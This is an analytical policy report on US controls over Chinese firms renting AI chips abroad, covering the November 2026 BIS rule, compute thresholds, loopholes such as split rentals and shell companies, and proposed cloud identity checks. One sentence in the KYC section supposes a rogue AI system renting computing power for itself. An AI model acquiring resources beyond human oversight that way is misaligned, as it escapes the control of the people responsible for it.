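The Diffusion Rule would not necessarily have prevented the deal, although Tom's Hardware writes that it would have. The order came to about 83 million TPP, roughly a tenth of Indonesia's ceiling of 790 million, so the ceiling alone would not have stopped it. An order that size would have needed a licence, which BIS could have refused or granted on condition that Indosat did not rent to Chinese companies.

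BIS now disputes the legality of some of the older arrangements. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the November 2026 rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using remotely.

A prosecutor could argue that the INF Tech deal needed an export licence. In the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the existing licence requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies with headquarters in China. Indosat bought its racks only after INF Tech had signed, so the prosecutor could say that Aivres exported them for INF Tech, regardless of who paid. The defence would answer that BIS had twice told the industry that its rules did not cover cloud computing. It would be harder to bring a case against a provider that bought chips for customers in general and found a Chinese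 one later.

### How the user changes while the chips stay put

Suppose BIS licenses chips for a cloud provider in Malaysia that names a local bank as one of its customers, and a trading company later takes over the bank's share of the computing capacity. The chips stay where they are, and the licence file still lists the bank as the customer.

The trading company may resell the computing time. An auditor with full access to the cloud provider's books would then learn only the trading company's name. To identify the actual user, the auditor would also need the trading company's books, and that company may be in a country that has no reason to help.

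The user can also divide its work among several providers and sites, so that each provider sees a customer of moderate size and none sees the total. Tan thinks that a developer could hide even the training of a leading model this way. Heim and Egan are more doubtful. They point out that training needs many chips with very fast connections between them, whereas a company that only runs a finished model can easily place copies in different data centres. Their view suggests that splitting up the work hides the everyday use of a model much better than its training. A developer might still train across a few large clusters, but it would have to rent each one from a provider that notices large customers.

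Finally, users can hide their owner behind a shell company, or the country they connect from behind a virtual private network. Even companies that hide nothing can be hard to classify. INF Tech has its headquarters in Shanghai, but its founder is an American citizen. Aivres is American, but Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company, indirectly owns a third of it. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies, then suspended the change as part of a trade truce. Inspur's stake in Aivres would have been too small for the change to apply.

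### Weekend rentals and seven-year contracts

How quickly a provider can replace one customer with another depends mostly on the size of the rental. Heim and Egan note that a provider can restrict or shut off access at any stage, so ending a rental takes hardly any time. Starting a large one takes longer. In 2023, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, and many providers designed clusters for a particular customer. Someone who wants a few dozen chips for a weekend can presumably skip this process, and the second customer of a large cluster can skip at least part of it because the cluster is already built.

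Chinese companies arranged their large rentals in advance. INF Tech signed its contract before Indosat had bought the chips, and the Malaysian fund found its customers before it ordered servers. Tan writes that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing power in contracts of five to seven years.

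Licensing can work for contracts like these because the provider knows who the customer is before it orders the hardware. BIS can therefore ask for the customer's name before deciding whether to approve the licence. A 90-day review would be far too slow for a weekend rental, but it is only about 5% of the length of a five-year contract.

Licensing is therefore more useful for rented chips than the ease of switching customers suggests, provided that serious training needs large clusters and that large clusters come with long contracts. Both seem to be true at present. However, a customer with a seven-year reservation can still sublet part of it next month, and BIS would not know unless the licence required a report. Licensing also helps only when BIS requires a licence. In 2025 BIS had no occasion to ask Indosat who its customer was, although Indosat could have answered before the racks left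 the factory.

### What 2,300 chips can do in 90 days

A control that takes months to act would be good enough if nobody could do much harm in that time. Suppose that each of INF Tech's 2,300 chips has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and that the company keeps all of them running at 40% of that speed. In 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) they perform

2,300 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

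The American government has ninety days to decide an ordinary licence application. A validated data centre reports every half year, and in that time the chips do twice as much computation as in ninety days. The table also gives the totals for Tencent's 15,000 chips under the same assumptions.

| Period | INF Tech, 2,300 chips | Tencent, 15,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
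| Half a year | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Five years | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

Tan considers INF Tech's chips sufficient to fine-tune the most advanced models, that is, to train existing models a little further for some purpose. Tan writes that the company would need "orders of magnitude" more chips to train a new one.

This is reasonable if "new" means a model that competes with the best in the world, but it is wrong about new models in general. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. (This follows the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text.) INF Tech's chips could do that computing in less than three weeks. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest of its Llama 3.1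 models, also from 2024, which would take the same chips about seven months.

For a higher benchmark, Heim and Egan calculate that a developer would need at least 48,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation, to perform 10^26 FLOP in 60 days. With Blackwell chips the number falls to about 21,000, which is still about nine times as many as INF Tech rents. So the company could train a complete model to the standard of 2024, but it would be far behind the leaders of 2026.

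The fine-tuning that Tan concedes may also matter more than it seems to, because a company that adapts a strong open model for military planning or hacking gets most of the model's abilities from the original developer and pays only for the fine-tuning.

This reassurance does not apply to Tencent. Its 15,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 86 days, slightly less than the time allowed for one licence decision. This assumes that Tencent uses all the chips for a single model without long interruptions. With half of them, it would need almost six months, still much less time than BIS took to act against Megaspeed.

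### Should Chinese companies be able to rent?

The argument for restricting rentals is largely about consistency. If BIS refuses to sell Blackwell chips to a Chinese company because of what the company could do with them, it makes little sense to let the company do the same things over a network. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, on loopholes that China "has been exploiting for years".

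Renting chips is not quite equivalent to owning them. Tan notes that armed forces need physical chips for autonomous weapons and for decisions during battle. But rented chips are more than enough for training leading models or analysing intelligence. Those are among the uses that worry BIS most, so the argument for treating rentals and sales consistently still holds.

Espionage is one of several reasons to leave rentals open anyway. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, but Tan writes that they are technically able to. If Chinese developers worked on American clouds, American agencies might learn how advanced the developers' models were.

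The documented rentals offer little support for this. INF Tech's provider is Indonesian and Tencent's is Japanese. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer third countries because they know that Washington can collect more intelligence inside the United States. Even American providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government, as *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out. Heim and Egan add that some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's work.

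A better argument for allowing rentals is that a cloud provider can cut off a customer the same day, whereas nobody in Washington can affect how a chip is used once it is in China. For this reason, Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban in December 2023. They proposed denying very large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List, and extending the restriction to others once the most advanced models posed significant dual-use risks. They expected the United States to notice those risks first because its developers were ahead.

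This argument has two weaknesses. First, a cut-off prevents only future computing, and a customer that has finished training keeps the model, so the government would have to act before it knew what the model could do. Second, Heim and Egan designed their proposal for American providers. Washington can threaten to block Indosat's next order of chips, but it cannot close an account there. BIS evidently believes that the risks Heim and Egan wanted to wait for have arrived, since its rule cites weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

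Tan also reports the argument that the United States can cut off China's rented computing only once, so it should wait until Chinese AI becomes more threatening. "Only once" seems too strong, because the United States barred the H200 from China and later allowed it, and it could bargain with access to rented chips in much the same way. Supporters of restrictions argue that renting weakens American leverage, because permission to buy the H200 is worth less to Beijing while Chinese companies can rent the more powerful Blackwells in Malaysia. China's lukewarm response to the H200 offer fits that explanation, but its wish to protect its own chipmakers explains the response equally well.

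AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by 5 December 2026, less than three weeks after the new rule took effect. The figure combines delays and cancellations, and some of the business may return once providers have licences or other customers. Nvidia argues that broad access to American chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Tan describes the counterargument that a Chinese developer can use the chips to catch up with American developers and then take their customers. The industry's disagreement is not surprising, because chipmakers and cloud providers would bear most of the cost of a restriction, while American AI developers would get much of the benefit.

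A restriction could also make smuggling more attractive. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis's data show that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If companies that lose their rentals turn to the same suppliers, nobody will be able to switch off their chips, as a provider can with rented ones. It is uncertain how many would do so, because a company can rent 15,000 chips with one contract, while smuggling that many takes a long series of risky shipments.

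China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, partly in response to that and partly because of American tariffs. Tan notes that China controls 93% of the world's production of magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. The two governments suspended their measures for a year, but China can bring its restrictions back at any time. This is a serious objection, and the only real answer is that it applies to every export control that hurts China. If the threat of retaliation kept the United States from restricting the renting of chips, it would have difficulty explaining why it restricts their sale.

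The last argument is that if American rules make it expensive to run a data centre with Nvidia chips, providers in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese ones, and their governments might adopt Chinese technical standards too. The region's market for shared data centre space should grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so the United States could lose a fast-growing market. Host countries also resent American rules about whom their own companies may serve. Restrictions might also encourage Beijing to develop its chip industry faster, though it already requires Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips and would probably continue to do so even if they could still rent American ones.

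For now, Chinese manufacturers have very few AI chips to export, so a provider in Jakarta that finds the American rules too burdensome cannot order the same amount of computing power from Huawei. The argument will become stronger as Chinese production grows.

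## The November 2026 rule on remote access, and the bill that would go further

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power. BIS introduced this requirement in an interim final rule, which took effect immediately and is open to public comment until 19 January 2027. The main provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or Country Group D:5. Chinese companies are by far the most important of these customers.

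Under the rule, BIS still controls the hardware but now also asks whom it will serve. The rule does not redefine renting as an export, so BIS's earlier opinions that cloud computing is a service outside the EAR still stand, though they protect much less business than before.

### What a supplier has to find out

Under § 744.24, Aivres would today need a licence before shipping the chips in the INF Tech deal. It had reportedly found INF Tech as a customer before it sold the chips to Indosat, so it knew they would serve a company headquartered in China. BIS would decide on the licence case by case, with no presumption for or against approval.

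If Aivres had known nothing about INF Tech, the answer would depend on the EAR's definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether parties in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control them. A supplier that ships hundreds of servers without asking who will use them takes a considerable risk.

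The section covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly, so a reseller between the data centre and the final customer does not remove the need for a licence. Building the chips into a foreign product does not remove it either. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made item normally falls outside the EAR if its share of controlled American content is small enough, but Morrison Foerster explain that a company cannot rely on this exception when it knows that the chips are going to a data centre covered by § 744.24.

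Ownership can be hard to judge even for a supplier that fulfils its duty to investigate. A customer falls under the section if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the listed places. A supplier should look into a connection such as Inspur's one-third stake in the parent of Aivres, but a minority stake does not by itself make the Chinese investor the ultimate parent. A Chinese start-up that moved its headquarters and its parent company to Singapore might also fall outside the section, even if its engineers stayed in Shanghai.

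### How many chips the threshold allows

A licence is necessary only if the data centre supplies such customers with more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

A data centre can have at most 758 H100s and stay below the limit. The maximum is lower for the newer Blackwell chips.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips without a licence |
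|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells many Blackwell chips in racks of 72. If each chip runs at the B200's speed, four racks are below the threshold and five exceed it. INF Tech's 32 racks are about seven times the threshold, and the 15,000 B200s that Tencent rents in Japan are 45 times the threshold.

The figure for the B300 is low because the EAR measures speed by TPP, which is calculated using whichever number format gives the highest score. The B300 is exceptionally fast with 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for running finished models, but only slightly faster than the B200 with the 16-bit numbers common in training. A customer with 200 B300s therefore has about a third less training capacity than one with 333 B200s, although both are at the limit.

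A Chinese company could rent 333 B200s without exceeding the threshold. At 40% utilisation, these chips perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They would need roughly four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's 2024 model V3, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The threshold therefore keeps a single rental well below what the leading developers now use for training, as BIS intended. It is less effective at restricting the running of advanced models, which BIS also wants to limit, because a company can run many copies of a finished model in separate places.

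The threshold also applies to capacity at a given moment, regardless of how long the customer rents it. A provider needs a licence to rent 400 B200s to a Chinese company for a weekend, but not to rent it 300 for a year, which would provide over a hundred times as much computing.

### One data centre or several

A provider could try to stay under the limit by splitting the chips it rents to a customer among several buildings. To prevent this, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider rents a Chinese company 300 B200s at each of three linked sites, the total is 32.4 million TPP, well over the threshold. If the sites operate separately, each supplies 10.8 million TPP and the provider does not need a licence.

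The customer can also split the rental itself. Seven unconnected providers could each rent INF Tech 333 B200s, for a total of 2,331, slightly more than it has in Jakarta. None of the seven would exceed the threshold, and none would necessarily know about the other rentals. Like any split rental, this would suit running a model better than training one. If INF Tech still connected the seven clusters over the internet to train a model, they might well count as linked data centres, but it would be hard to argue that the providers knew that.

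It is less clear how the threshold applies when several Chinese companies use the same building. If two unrelated Shenzhen companies each rent 200 B200s from one data centre, each has 7.2 million TPP and together they have 14.4 million. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". The law firm also advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which makes more sense if all Chinese customers count together. It says the industry should comment on the threshold and on how computing power is added up.

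Adding customers' chip counts together would be the safer reading for BIS, since companies that look unrelated may have a common owner. But it would be awkward for a public cloud, because a new Chinese customer using ten chips could put the provider over the limit.

### Customers who arrive later

The rule covers later changes of use as well as the first delivery. Otherwise, a data centre could buy chips for local customers and sign up a Chinese company the following week without a licence. When a data centre starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips have been in the same racks for years. The rule applies to whoever has the chips at that point, including someone who took no part in the original sale.

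This is the largest change from the earlier position, which treated the cloud provider as the end user no matter who logged in. Suppose a Japanese provider owns 2,000 B200s and rents 250 of them, or 9 million TPP, to a Chinese games company. If the games company later asks for another 100, its total would rise to 12.6 million TPP, and the provider would need a licence before granting access to them.

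The licence is an ex ante control, but BIS cannot independently tell when somebody should have applied for one. Shipping chips across a border involves an export filing, a carrier and usually a customs officer, whereas the games company gets its extra 100 chips when an employee changes a setting in the provider's software. If the provider doesn't report the change, BIS will learn of it only by checking afterwards, for example by inspecting the provider's billing records or following up a tip from a competitor.

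BIS gets another chance when the provider next buys chips. A supplier has to consider what it knows at the time of each sale, so Nvidia or a server maker should ask again who the provider's customers are. This gives a company with a lot to lose a fairly regular check on providers that order every few months, but no check on those that have stopped buying.

The rule places the duty to apply on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". These can be different companies, and each could assume, or later claim to have assumed, that another would apply. A sensible owner will now require its provider by contract to report any Chinese customer.

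The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" creates a similar difficulty. These are programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video an app plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted them because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, Chinese retailers and social media companies would have needed licensed providers to run their ordinary business abroad.

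The exemption is hard to enforce because a recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, and ByteDance develops both. If it rented 5,000 B200s to recommend videos and then used them at night to train a language model, the customer, the contract and the number of chips would all stay the same. Only somebody who could see what the chips were doing, or infer it from their patterns of use, would know that the exemption no longer applied.

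### Rentals that began before the rule

Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027. They have to obtain it by then, and an application that is still pending may not be enough. Since the American government can take 90 days to decide an ordinary application, a provider that spent the first month working out who owned its customers could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. (A separate 30-day grace period covers some shipments that were already on their way.)

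A provider that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is milder than an order to stop, probably because the EAR controls exports, reexports and transfers, and a provider that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips does not obviously do any of these. BIS can still refuse to let the provider have more chips.

Like the loss of validated status, this mainly threatens companies that need to keep buying American chips. Datasection, whose chips Tencent uses near Osaka, would find it hard to grow without Nvidia. But a provider with one large customer on a multi-year contract might decide to keep taking that customer's payments and never buy another American chip. The customer could train several models in that time.

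BIS's contestable claims about the legality of older rentals put providers in a difficult position, because a company that applies for a licence by February tells BIS exactly which Chinese customers it has been serving. Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider their enforcement risk. BIS would probably have received more applications if it had explicitly promised not to pursue providers who come forward.

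### Licences for five countries

The second main part of the rule sets licence requirements by destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

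American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt from the requirement for the five countries, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. BIS has a reasonable ground for the distinction, since American courts can reach Microsoft's managers and bank accounts. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in the countries where they are investing most heavily.

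The exemption does not extend to § 744.24, so Microsoft's Malaysian data centre would need a licence, like any other provider, to supply a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP. The table shows how the two requirements combine for rentals above the threshold.

| Source of the computing power rented to a Chinese company | Licence since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| New chips for a Japanese provider | Yes, because of the customer |
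| New chips for a Malaysian provider | Yes, because of the country and the customer |
| New chips for an American provider in Malaysia | Yes, because of the customer |
| Chips already in a foreign data centre, new Chinese customer | Yes, because of the change of use |
| Chips in the United States | No |

An advantage of licensing by country is that it applies regardless of what the supplier knows about the end customer. A supplier that claims it had never heard of a Chinese customer still knows that it is shipping to Kuala Lumpur. The requirement also has BIS review each large order from a local company before the chips leave. Under such a rule, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary would have had to ask for permission before it bought nearly $2 billion worth of chips.

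Smugglers can respond by using other countries. Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, expects their networks to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. He could quickly add a small country whose demand for servers suddenly rose, but adding Japan would be much harder because its companies both supply the chip industry and buy from it.

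BIS also threatens import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. Until now, host countries have had little reason to help. Singapore, for example, could investigate Megaspeed only for false declarations. The effect of the threats is hard to predict, and they could easily produce both cooperation and resentment.

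The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries that face a licence requirement to order advanced chips from foreign factories. Without this restriction, a Chinese company that can no longer rent Nvidia's chips in Malaysia might set up a design firm there and have its own chips made.

### Who wrote the rule, and who will apply it

Companies had long expected a rule on remote access. Shortly before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The rule came out in the week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal.

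Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement is consistent with the dispute over Megaspeed, in which the treasury secretary publicly complained that the Commerce Department was blocking action.

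The rule's origin matters because its effect depends on BIS, the part of Commerce that runs the licensing system. Section 744.24 tells BIS only to decide case by case, so officials could refuse nearly every application to serve a Chinese company or approve most of them with conditions. Other departments can object to an approval and take the dispute to more senior officials, as they can with any licence, but they cannot make BIS inspect an overseas data centre, such as one in Johor.

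The choice may also depend on relations with China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) contrasts strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing power with a "transactional" approach, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Licences for rented computing power would suit this path because the government could grant more of them when it wanted something from Beijing.

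Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, considers the new controls the most serious effort so far to close the loopholes, but argues that significant ones remain. Both points seem right. BIS would have had a decision to make on every large foreign rental described in the preceding section if the rule had applied, but the rule gives it no new way to find undeclared rentals.

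### The first three weeks

The clearest early effect is the more than $12 billion of cloud business that SemiAnalysis has counted as delayed or cancelled. Until the February deadline, observers will not be able to tell providers that are waiting for a licence from those that have given up.

SemiAnalysis does not seem to expect the rentals to end. In a report from early December, it forecast that large Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of data centres abroad between 2026 and 2029, or about 26% growth a year, according to Rogelberg. The forecast suggests that Chinese companies plan to keep expanding outside China whatever BIS decides. It does not necessarily mean that the rule will fail, because a leased data centre can hold chips that need no licence, such as Chinese ones, and can run recommender systems.

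Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, predicts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind competitors. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the earlier gap at three to six months. If both are right, Chinese developers could fall another three to six months behind.

Little of this could be due to the remote access rule alone. As Parekh points out, the American government and AI companies moved in the same month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ahmed lists export controls as only one of several pressures. Existing rentals can continue until February, and a model that a Chinese company releases this winter will have been mostly trained before the rule took effect. Evidence from the models is unlikely before the second half of 2027, and it will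 be hard to separate the effect of rented chips from that of the other pressures.

### Rentals inside the United States

A Chinese company can still rent as many Nvidia chips as it likes from a data centre in Virginia or Texas. BIS writes that § 744.24 applies to data centres "wherever located", but a supplier needs the licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Delivering chips to an American data centre is none of these, so Nvidia doesn't need the licence, whoever the data centre serves.

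The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that China gets about 13% of its remote access to American AI chips from data centres in the United States, as Rogelberg reports. ByteDance accounts for most of that. By the end of 2026, it will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers, though the estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000.

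A range that wide also makes the 13% uncertain. Suppose for simplicity that ByteDance accounts for the whole American share. If 60,000 chips are 13% of the total, the other 87% comes to about 400,000 chips in other countries. Holding that number fixed, the American share would be

10,000 ÷ 410,000 ≈ 2%

at the bottom of ByteDance's range, and

200,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 33%

at the top. The gap in the rule could be trivial, or it could be a third of the whole problem.

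Even the lowest figure, 10,000 chips, is 30 times the threshold that applies abroad, assuming each chip is as fast as a B200. If ByteDance used them all to train one model at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months. The central estimate of 60,000 chips would take three weeks.

ByteDance may not be using them for that. It still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, and Rogelberg notes that some of the American rentals may not serve Chinese AI laboratories. Recommending videos to Americans would be exempt even under the foreign rule. Outsiders cannot tell how ByteDance divides the chips between the two uses, though the cloud providers may have some idea.

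Chinese companies have rented relatively few chips in the United States, mostly because they could rent in Malaysia or Japan and keep their data out of easy reach of American intelligence agencies. The rule now requires a licence for those rentals, which makes renting in the United States more attractive, since it is the one large market where Chinese companies do not need one. If rentals in the United States replaced a quarter of the estimated 400,000 chips abroad, the American total would rise from 60,000 to 160,000. American data centres may not have that much spare capacity, and some Chinese companies will prefer weaker chips to American surveillance.

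One argument for leaving it open is that American authorities can monitor and cut off a customer in Texas much more easily than one in Jakarta. But BIS has not given this as its reason, and it has not required American providers to monitor any customers. It probably left it open because its powers over exports do not clearly cover a service that an American company provides from within the United States.

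On 3 December, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, told the Senate Banking Committee that there was "largely no difference" between using them remotely and possessing them, and that remote access had been "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He was largely right about the law, because BIS had allowed cloud rentals since 2009. But if there is so little difference, the case for controlling sales while ignoring domestic rentals is weak.

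### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close the gap by expanding what the government can control. The EAR rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the executive branch power to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would add remote access to that list. Remote access roughly means a foreign party using a controlled item through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from a different location than the item.

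With that addition, the location of the chips would no longer matter. When an engineer in Beijing logs in to a cluster of controlled chips in Texas, the chips stay in the United States, but a foreign party is using them over a network. BIS could require the American provider to obtain a licence before allowing that access.

The bill would also give the controls on foreign data centres a stronger legal basis. At present, BIS has to identify an export or a transfer before it can require a licence, which is difficult when a provider merely continues an old contract. If access itself were controlled, each further day of service could need authorisation. BIS would not have to rely on threats about future chips, and could act against a provider that had no plans to buy more.

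The bill would give BIS the power to require licences for rentals like ByteDance's, but BIS would first have to write a rule specifying which chips, customers and amounts need one. That could take a long time, judging by the wait for the November rule. The government might also choose not to use the power, or use it only while relations with China are bad.

The bill's prospects in the Senate are uncertain. The lopsided House vote shows that members of both parties support the idea. But an earlier version also passed the House, as part of a larger package on China, and then stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The present version went to the Senate Banking Committee, and BIS issued its own rule in November without waiting for the bill.

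Industry groups and foreign governments object that the bill would give BIS sweeping new power over a service that crosses borders. They have a point about its breadth. Someone in Shenzhen who types a question into an American chatbot is also using an H100 through a network, and so is a Brazilian hospital that sends scans to an American server for analysis. If every such use counted as remote access, BIS would have legal authority over a large part of the internet, even if it intended to use only a fraction of that authority.

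BIS could avoid most of this by applying its existing limits, setting the same threshold of 12 million TPP for American data centres and exempting services that offer only a finished model. A foreign government might still worry that a later administration would lower the threshold or add its country to the list, because BIS could change limits set by regulation without another vote in Congress. The Senate could address that worry by writing a minimum threshold into the bill, although a number fixed in 2026 would need revision as chips became faster.

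## Identity checks and reporting by cloud providers

The November 2026 rule requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies, so it works only if cloud providers find out who their customers are. Banks have had to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious customers to the government for decades. Researchers and officials have proposed that cloud providers do the same.

### From hackers to AI models

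The American government first took up identity checks because hackers were renting American servers for their attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. In January 2021 an executive order required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify the identity of their foreign customers.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) applies know-your-customer (KYC) checks to AI development. The scheme covers only customers whose total FLOP exceeds a threshold, which the government would revise as training becomes more efficient. Providers could find these customers from their billing records. They would then verify the customers' identities, keep records, and report any that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim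 add that the checks could stop a rogue AI system from renting computers for itself, because it is not a legal entity.

Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles. As securers, they protect customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they store data on who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they confirm who the customer is and some facts about the work, such as whether it involves training a large model. As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines already do much of this when they check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding.

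According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud provider cannot currently determine details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. If BIS wanted to know whether a model was meant for a weapons programme, the provider would mostly have to rely on what the customer said.

### The January 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules to carry out both the 2021 order and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Each American provider would write its own identification programme and collect at least the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would have to verify the identities of only its foreign customers, and it would make its foreign resellers verify theirs. BIS left out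 national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

Providers would also have to report any transaction that they knew could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department would decide which models counted, and the October 2023 order set an interim threshold of 10^26 FLOP. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would need about 18 months of continuous training to reach that threshold, so only very large customers would have appeared in these reports. The identity checks had no such threshold and extended to free trials and to services that only deliver web pages faster.

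The proposal never became a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed it as not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy. By then President Trump had revoked the October 2023 order, which was the legal basis for the training reports. He did not revoke the 2021 order at the same time, so the identity checks still had a legal basis, but American providers still have no binding duty to carry them out.

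The government has instead imposed KYC duties deal by deal. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), it has attached many of the Diffusion Rule's requirements to individual agreements and licences, including those for H200s. This approach covers providers that need a licence to get their chips, but a provider in Texas doesn't need one, so BIS has no licence to attach the duty to.

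Even if it had taken effect, the 2024 rule would not have covered most of the rentals that now worry BIS. It applied to American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries, and to independent foreign companies such as Indosat only if they resold an American provider's service.

### One customer, checked step by step

Avellar and Grunewald set out a KYC procedure written mainly for chip sellers, but a cloud provider could follow most of it. For example, a company registered in Thailand might ask an American provider for six months' use of 300 Blackwell chips and say that it designs drugs.

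The provider first checks the company's legal name, registration number, address and directors against the Thai business register. It then searches for the names of the company and its directors on the Entity List and on the American lists of sanctioned parties and military end users.

Next the provider has to identify the customer's beneficial owners, which the 2024 proposal defined as anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If five investors hold 20% each, none of them meets the ownership test, and the provider has to judge which of them, if any, exercises substantial control. Commercial services such as WireScreen search corporate filings for links to listed companies, but they can miss an owner if their data are old or incomplete.

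The provider also asks what the chips are for and whether the answer fits the company's business. At $5 per chip-hour, the rental costs

300 × 4,320 hours × $5 ≈ $6.5 million.

If a company's accounts show annual sales of $800,000, too little to cover its cloud bill, somebody else is probably paying. The accounts may be false, so Avellar and Grunewald would leave the comparison of sales and spending to accredited auditors with local expertise. They still rate its effectiveness as low, because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company that plausibly needs a lot of computing power.

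Other warning signs might be a payment from an unrelated company, or engineers who always log in from Shenzhen. BIS calls deliberately avoiding such facts "self-blinding", and gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the goods for.

If the Thai company explains everything, the provider records the answers and opens the account. If it doesn't, the provider can refuse, but that protects only this provider, because the company can apply to another one the same day. A report to BIS would at least give officials a chance to investigate before another provider accepts the company.

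### Auditing the checks

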